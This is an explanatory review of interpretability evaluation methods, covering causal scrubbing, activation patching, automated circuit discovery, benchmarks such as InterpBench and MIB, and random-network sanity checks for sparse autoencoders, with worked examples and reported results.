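A high score means the network's average loss on the chosen dataset hardly changes when all the permitted swaps happen together, so the network can do without the information the hypothesis leaves out. The score is much less informative about what the hypothesis includes.

In the two-bit network, A and B each hold one bit, so the hypothesis that each holds both is false. It still recovers 100%, because a swap at A or B requires an input with the same x1 and x2, which changes nothing. The most extreme case is an interpretation in which every node carries the entire input. It permits no real swaps, so it scores 100% on any network. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how many swaps the hypothesis allowed.

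Redrawing the graph is another way an explanation can invent structure. The redrawn graph has to match the network's output on every possible input, but it may compute that output by different steps. For example, if the inputs can only be positive whole numbers, the test allows a researcher to replace the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n+1)/2 and then scrub the formula. Chan and colleagues call this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach", but they kept it because nearly every experiment they wanted to run depended on some redrawing.

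The dataset also limits what the method can test. If two features always occur together in it, no swap can separate them, and a detector for one will pass as a detector for the other. Some hypotheses allow swaps only between texts so unusual that the dataset contains just one, so those hypotheses go untested. Continuous features cause a similar problem because the method requires exact equality. If a node records a proportion, the method can't swap its activation at 0.50 for one at 0.51, even if the network treats the two alike.

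### How false hypotheses pass

Errors in a hypothesis can offset each other. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts of the network add 3. A hypothesis that names only the induction head gets the correct total of 10 but misses two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, but more likely if a researcher keeps adding helpful parts to a hypothesis until the total comes out right.

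Averaging over inputs allows another kind of cancellation. In the two-bit example, suppose the quantity to explain is the network's average output, which is 1/4. Redrawing x2 or both bits leaves the average at 1/4, so every hypothesis passes even though individual outputs change. Comparing outputs one input at a time would prevent this, but Chan and colleagues decided against it because researchers would then also have to explain noise, including the arbitrary outputs of an untrained network.

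Random draws can even improve a network. If its output contains a noise term and the hypothesis splits that term into two equal halves with separate draws, the variance of the noise falls by half. Similarly, when the researchers in the bracket study split the third head's input at each position into several parts and drew most of them from different strings, the score rose from 77% to 84%, although the more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy. The extra mixing had diluted the false alarms, and the researchers rejected the improvement as illegitimate.

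The most extreme case is a guessing game they invented. A network has to guess a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, it gains 2 points for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it gains 10 for a right guess and loses 20 for a wrong one. It can always decline for 0. Its best policy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which scores 0.25 points a round on average. Suppose someone claims that the network outputs the correct answer in hard rounds. For a hard round, scrubbing draws a replacement with the same claimed output. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the network happened to guess that bit, so it now scores 10. The average rises to about 2.6 points, more than ten times the network's actual score. Here the implausibly high score would reveal the error, but a smaller increase could offset the drop in score caused by leaving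 a real mechanism out of the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis in any way that changes its score. In the bracket study, the adversary would require the parts at each position to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would return to 77%. Chan and colleagues had no way to combine two hypotheses that redraw the network in incompatible ways. Researchers returned to choosing ablations adversarially in 2026.

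### Is the test too strict?

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, welcomed the method in a comment on Redwood Research's post but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. The results give his concern some support, since a hypothesis that is roughly right everywhere may still score badly. In the induction study, scores of 51%, 79% and 90% from separate tests fell to 35% when the tests were combined. In the bracket study, one stray activation among dozens could reverse an answer.

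Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, replied to this kind of criticism in later comments on the post. He argued that the method makes explanations look bad because they are bad, and that no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Causal scrubbing helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability work a few months later. Not every hypothesis does badly under the test, however. Another commenter reported that an explanation of a toy network for modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

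A few months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct, but he couldn't say whether one with a much lower score was mostly right or useless. He suggested using the score to search for explanations, then judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. This seems the right approach, since an explanation can score 87% while ignoring the input.

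### Comparison with interchange interventions

A separate line of research had already developed similar swaps. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, it began in 2020 with a study of how transformers handle negation and word meaning when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. In its basic experiment, the interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one node the activation it has on a second input, called the source. They then make the matching change in the proposed algorithm and check whether its output agrees with the network's.

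In the two-bit network, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, giving A its value from the source changes x1 to 1. Under the algorithm, the output should then change from 0 to 1, and it does. If the hypothesis is that A holds x1, causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two inputs differ in x1. It makes only swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the proposed algorithm only to select inputs and never intervenes on it. The test therefore can't establish that a change in the network corresponds to a change in the algorithm.

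*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. For example, causal scrubbing accepts the false claim that A and B each hold both bits. Suppose the proposed algorithm outputs 1 only if all four supposed copies of the bits are 1. If the base input is (1, 1) and A is given its activation from (1, 0), the algorithm now contains a 0 and predicts an output of 0. But the real A passes on only x1, which is still 1, so the network outputs 1 and this interchange intervention exposes the error.

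Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than an ordinary interchange intervention when a network has several overlapping routes. Suppose the input feeds nodes B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output. An interchange intervention can mix at most two inputs in the output, because replacing B and C with their activations from two source inputs cuts off the base input entirely. Causal scrubbing uses a separate input for each of the three routes, so it can reject a hypothesis whose error appears only when three inputs are mixed.

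Researchers usually use both tests to check only the network's output. If a network always gives the same answer, a hypothesis can describe any internal computation and still pass both. Detecting such invented structure requires comparing the intermediate steps as well, which requires a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's values.

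## Circuit discovery and the benchmarks that test it, from 2022

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis that the researcher has to supply. For language models, the hypothesis usually starts from a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour. The parts, or nodes, are usually attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Circuit researchers often study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. It has 32,491 edges, of which a circuit may keep from a few dozen to about a thousand.

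A circuit can't run alone because its nodes still need input from the rest of the model. Researchers have to supply substitute values for that input, so the output depends on those values as well as on the circuit. A circuit can therefore give the right answer without showing how the full model gets it.

### Activation patching

Researchers look for circuits with activation patching, which makes the same kind of swap as an interchange intervention. They run the model on a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour, but replace one activation with its value from a run on a corrupted prompt that lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. If the output changes a lot, the activation carried information that the behaviour needs. They can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the answer.

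Corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a network gives the right answer when either of two heads finds a name. Corrupting one head changes nothing, so neither seems necessary. Restoring one head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so each seems sufficient. If the network needs both heads, the results reverse.

### The indirect-object circuit

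The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

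The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what a head sends directly to a chosen destination.

1. Three heads in the late layers directly raised the score of the right name. They attended mostly to "Mary" and copied whatever they attended to. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.
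2. Four heads in the middle layers turned the name movers' attention away from "John". When the researchers patched all four, more of that attention went to "John".
3. Earlier heads supplied those four with the position of the first "John". Some of them looked for an earlier copy of the current token, and others were induction heads.

Together these heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

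When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that push against the right answer, for a total of 26 of the model's 144 heads. They left every MLP running throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit omits computation that the behaviour depends on.

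### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside it with its average activation over the three-name prompts. Let F(C) be the average logit difference that the circuit C then gives, and F(M) that of the full model. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of nodes in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means ablating the nodes in K as well. The circuit and the model should stay alike when someone damages both in the same way.
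- Minimality: for every node v in the circuit, there should be a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v makes a difference at least once those other nodes are gone.

Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one route is faithful but not complete, because ablating that route leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still answers through the other. A circuit with both routes is minimal even though removing a single node doesn't hurt performance, because each node matters once the other route is gone.

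The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. Every head contributed at least 1% under some choice of K. There are too many possible sets K to test them all for completeness. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small completeness gaps, but a greedy search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. Those sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

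A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two opposing heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the full circuit. Ablating random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The most convincing evidence for the circuit is a prediction it led to. If the model discards the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. With this sentence added, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand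 what the heads do on them.

### Automatic search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and visits the nodes from the output back to the input. For each edge into a node, it substitutes the edge's value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the KL divergence from the original model rises. If the rise is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently.

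ACDC decides whether to remove edges one at a time, so the order can matter. If either of two edges is enough on its own, the algorithm may remove the one it reaches first and then have to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected the result.

Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm, ACDC, on circuits that people had already found. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the hand-found circuit, and recovered all five types of component. On the indirect-object task, it missed the heads that oppose the right answer unless the threshold was very low. They warn that such comparisons are of limited use because the people who found the reference circuits probably included some edges that don't matter and missed others that do.

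Conmy and colleagues also ran the search methods on "reset" networks, which lacked the trained network's ability to continue repeated text. All the methods matched the trained network's outputs much better than the reset networks' outputs. But two older methods also made some progress on the reset networks when they ablated parts by setting them to zero. The researchers took this as a sign that those methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

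ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced those runs with an estimate from gradients, known as edge attribution patching (EAP):

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that passes along an edge, L is the measure of performance, and the gradient comes from the clean run. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest absolute scores.

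EAP ranked the edges of hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But when Syed and colleagues checked its estimates of patching effects on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and overstated them about twofold. So a method can agree well with hand-found circuits and still be wrong about the effects of patching individual edges.

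EAP also has the saturation problem of plain gradients. With KL divergence as the measure, every score is zero, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, adapted integrated gradients to address this. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Both methods' circuits shared most of their nodes with the reference circuits, and Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a known circuit cannot replace testing faithfulness.

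### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared how seven earlier studies tested faithfulness and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the test on the indirect-object circuit, which had a published score of 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
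| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Substitute values from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Compute the averages over more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of the logit differences | Much higher |

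The first change matters most for the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. A node-level test keeps every connection between heads in the circuit, including those the description leaves out. When Miller and colleagues kept only the described edges at the described positions, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit then favored the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the omitted connections must normally weaken that preference. Someone who had started with this test might have looked for those connections and found a different circuit.

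The last change is whether to average the logit differences before computing the percentage, or to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% under the first method, even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt. Under the second, it scores 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the indirect-object circuit varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

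Choosing an ablation also means choosing a task. Averaging a head's activation over prompts that all call for a name removes the information about which name it is, but not that the answer is a name. Setting the activation to zero removes both. A researcher who uses zeros will therefore find a circuit that includes the steps for deciding to output a name, while one who uses averages will find a circuit without those steps.

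Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a network whose algorithm is known. At each position in a string, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The edge therefore seems unnecessary under resampling, which replaces the positions with identical ones, but essential under zeroing, which destroys them. Conmy and colleagues had included such edges in the correct circuits for two of these networks but searched for the circuits by resampling, and none of their three search methods recovered them perfectly. All three did when Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits using the same ablation as the search and made every method work on edges.

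### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A score of 87% means little without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Each of the three strict tests takes as its null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal in some respect, and the circuit fails if the test rejects that hypothesis at the 5% level.

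- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse. The probability must be within 0.1 of one half.
- Independence: once someone knocks out the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance. Any dependence means that the rest of the network still holds information relevant to the task.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. An edge of the circuit had to have a larger effect than 90% of these.

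They tested six circuits, two of which came from networks built to contain them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("greater-than") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

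The greater-than and indirect-object circuits, which failed every test, come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and documentation circuits come from much smaller transformers. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a test with too little data also fails to reject its null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real difference. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that always does slightly worse than the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

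Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness isn't due to chance. In the test of necessity, knocking out any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than knocking out random edges from the rest of the network. But for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, corrupting the whole model did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone. That shouldn't happen if damage measures importance, and it stopped happening when the researchers used zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. They conclude that knocking out a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

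### Networks with known circuits

Circuits found by hand make poor answer keys because they are incomplete. The indirect-object circuit is also now famous, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) suggests that an AI agent asked to find it might simply remember it. In an answer reproduced in the paper, GPT-5 describes the circuit's classes of heads, gives some of their numbers, and cites published work that it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

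The alternative is to build networks whose circuits are known in advance. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, produced the two built-in circuits above. A search method that recovers such a circuit has found the network's real mechanism, at least relative to a choice of ablation. But compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no activation has to serve several purposes.

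In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit. They assigned each step of the target algorithm, usually a compiled Tracr network, to a part of the new transformer. During training, they made matching interchange interventions on both networks and penalised the new one whenever its output differed from the target's.

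An earlier version of this training never intervened on parts with no assigned step, so those parts could contribute to the computation unnoticed. For example, a network could compute 3x + 2 correctly and respond correctly to every swap in its assigned part while other parts still affected the answer. The stricter training that Gupta and colleagues introduced also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main models until each passed every swap of both kinds on held-out data. The full collection has 86 models, 85 with circuits from Tracr programs and one with a simplified indirect-object circuit.

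On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat an older method that learns which nodes to keep. EAP-IG also did well, but plain EAP did poorly. Syed and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on circuits identified by hand, where EAP did better than ACDC overall.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set out to compare methods on a common footing. Their benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For a circuit C, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

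f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
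- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. It penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

CPR can exceed 1. EAP-IG reaches 1.85 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, so its circuits, averaged over all sizes, prefer the right answer almost twice as strongly as the model does. The scores above 100% that worried Miller and colleagues therefore raise CPR. CPR is suitable for finding the parts that help with a task, but CMD better measures whether a circuit behaves like the model.

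The areas also give large circuits most of the weight. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges, and the curve then rises in a straight line to 1, the CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75, so beating them is a weak test. The circuits a person could hope to read, those with 1% of the edges or fewer, could recover nothing and add only about 0.01 to the score.

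Both measures compare outputs. Only one part of the benchmark checks circuits against a known mechanism. It uses a small model, based on InterpBench, with a planted indirect-object circuit, and scores methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is 1 when a method ranks every edge in the circuit above every edge outside it, and about 0.5 when it ranks edges at random.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | AUROC, planted circuit |
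|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

All the figures are for the indirect-object task. Exact patching gave the circuits closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour, yet it ranked the planted edges worse than random scores did. EAP with average values was second best on the planted circuit but far behind most of the other methods on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues name the input-blending version of EAP-IG the best method overall because of its output scores, but it came sixth on the planted circuit, behind plain EAP. These comparisons involve different models, and the researchers gave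 exact patching fewer examples because it is so slow. Still, the results give no reason to assume that the method with the best output score is also the best at finding mechanisms.

Exact patching may also do badly because it tests each edge separately. The effect of removing several parts together can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

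The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given step of an algorithm. In 17 + 25, for instance, the proposed algorithm carries a 1. If a researcher replaces the activations said to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method that learns directions in the activations from such examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw activations. This test goes further than comparing ordinary outputs, because the proposed algorithm has to predict the effect of an intervention, but it still measures only the model's answer.

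*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest scores, from a shared task held later in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the best CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 2.30 to 2.43. Another dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and reached a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.01 on Qwen, level with the best earlier methods. The paper gives no scores on the planted circuit for any of the new entries, so the progress it reports is in matching outputs.

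### From planted circuits to trained models

To check how realistic their planted circuits are, Gupta and colleagues compared their transformers and compiled networks with normally trained transformers on 11 tasks. In each model, they ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at various thresholds. The accuracy of their transformers correlated more strongly with that of the normally trained ones than the accuracy of the compiled networks did. This makes their transformers better test subjects than compiled networks, but the normally trained transformers were small and each did a single simple task.

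A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same parts, while each model in InterpBench has one task and therefore little training pressure to use an activation for several purposes. InterpBench's strict training also penalises any influence from outside the circuit. GPT-2 small was trained without that penalty, and its hand-found circuit includes eight backup heads as well as two that push against the correct answer. The planted version of that circuit has just three steps. A method that fails on a planted circuit probably shouldn't be trusted on a language model, but success there shows only that it can find a circuit when a single, sharply bounded one exists.

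Evidence from trained language models suggests there often isn't one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They searched three times under each condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

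The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggested that the models don't handle rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference in mechanism "phantom specialization". Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits helped on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also indicated that the models represent the tokens in interchangeable ways. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same job.

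Their result extends to real language models a finding by Méloux and colleagues, who listed all 85 perfect sub-networks of a tiny XOR network. Two circuits may differ because of the search rather than the model, so anyone who treats each circuit as a separate mechanism risks inventing structure. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that six of them used different parts for each rule. In those six models, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their edges. The tests could still have missed very small differences between bands in the Pythia models, or differences inside a single head.

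The study also compared node-level and edge-level tests of a circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's nodes, as many evaluations do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected. Miller and colleagues had seen the opposite in the indirect-object circuit, where keeping only the chosen edges gave higher scores. Neither test reliably gives higher scores, but only the edge-level test evaluates the circuit that the search returned. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend the edge-level test, and suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

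## Sparse autoencoders and the random-network test, from 2023

Understanding a circuit made of attention heads and MLPs depends on understanding those parts, and the single neurons inside an MLP are often no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find such directions in the first network's activations, and they call these directions features. Because the SAE is trained separately and for a different goal, its features may not be the units that the model uses.

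### What the loss rewards

The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of feature activations, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the vector:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d are the SAE's own weights. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of directions. Training minimises

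‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the feature activations, so it pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and λ sets the strength of that push. Some newer SAEs, such as TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons.

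This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with x afterwards. The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", or the four combinations. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and have length 1, a blue square is a vector of length √2. The "blue" and "square" features reconstruct it exactly with activations of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combinations, which the model doesn't use.

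The reconstruction term has a similar problem. The post gives the hypothetical example of an MLP that uses ten neurons to approximate the square of a number. The next layer reads only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations, and the other nine directions are by-products of the calculation. The loss penalizes errors in all ten directions equally, so it doesn't favor capturing the one that the next layer reads.

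### Structure that comes from the text

Activations depend on the data as well as the weights. If a model takes two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve, its activations will follow a version of that curve even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated. An SAE could then learn features for different stretches of the curve. These features would describe the data correctly but have no role in the model.

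Something similar can happen with language. The word "papers" enters a transformer as the same embedding every time, so the activations it produces will tend to resemble one another whatever the weights are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put this in mathematical form. Let x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of concepts, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

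Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE could still find it. This argument covers only multiplication by a matrix. In experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network with ReLUs made both word vectors and pure noise easier to reconstruct sparsely, so random networks may even add sparse structure.

Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the problem, so they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and they couldn't make much sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

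### SAEs on random networks

Heap and colleagues ran this control on much larger models, using the automated scores that researchers now rely on because nobody can read tens of thousands of features by hand. It is the SAE counterpart of the randomisation test for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

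- the ordinary trained model
- a model whose weights are all random numbers, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding

For each of 100 features from each SAE, a language model read passages on which the feature fired and wrote an explanation. It then saw passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature fires. The score is the AUROC of these judgements, so 0.5 is chance.

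On the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low on the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Reconstruction measures for the trained and randomised networks were also closer to each other than to those for the control. A high average score on a large model therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

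One measure did separate the two. For each feature, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over tokens,

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the passages where it fires most. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised ones it stayed low, and typical features fired only on "small" or "tasks". Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched a simple explanation.

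Commenters in a forum thread on the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defended SAEs with much the same point. "Fires on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to test, so features of that kind raise a random network's average score. One commenter pointed to a feature that tracks position in the text and argued that an SAE on a random network wouldn't find such a feature. This is a good objection to the score, but Heap and colleagues were criticising the score too. They accept that trained models have more abstract features, and add that an SAE on a random network might faithfully describe the simple things the network does.

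### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline freezes the decoder, so that the feature directions stay random. Another freezes the encoder, so that random weights largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

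The researchers compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures: automated explanations, explained variance, probing and causal editing. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. In probing, a simple classifier tries to recognise a property such as the sentiment of a review, using either the single most informative feature or the top five. In causal editing, the researchers copy some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French, and the score averages these two kinds of success. The table gives results for one common type of SAE, with 73,728 features, on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B.

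| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated explanations and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, because no single baseline does so on every measure. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

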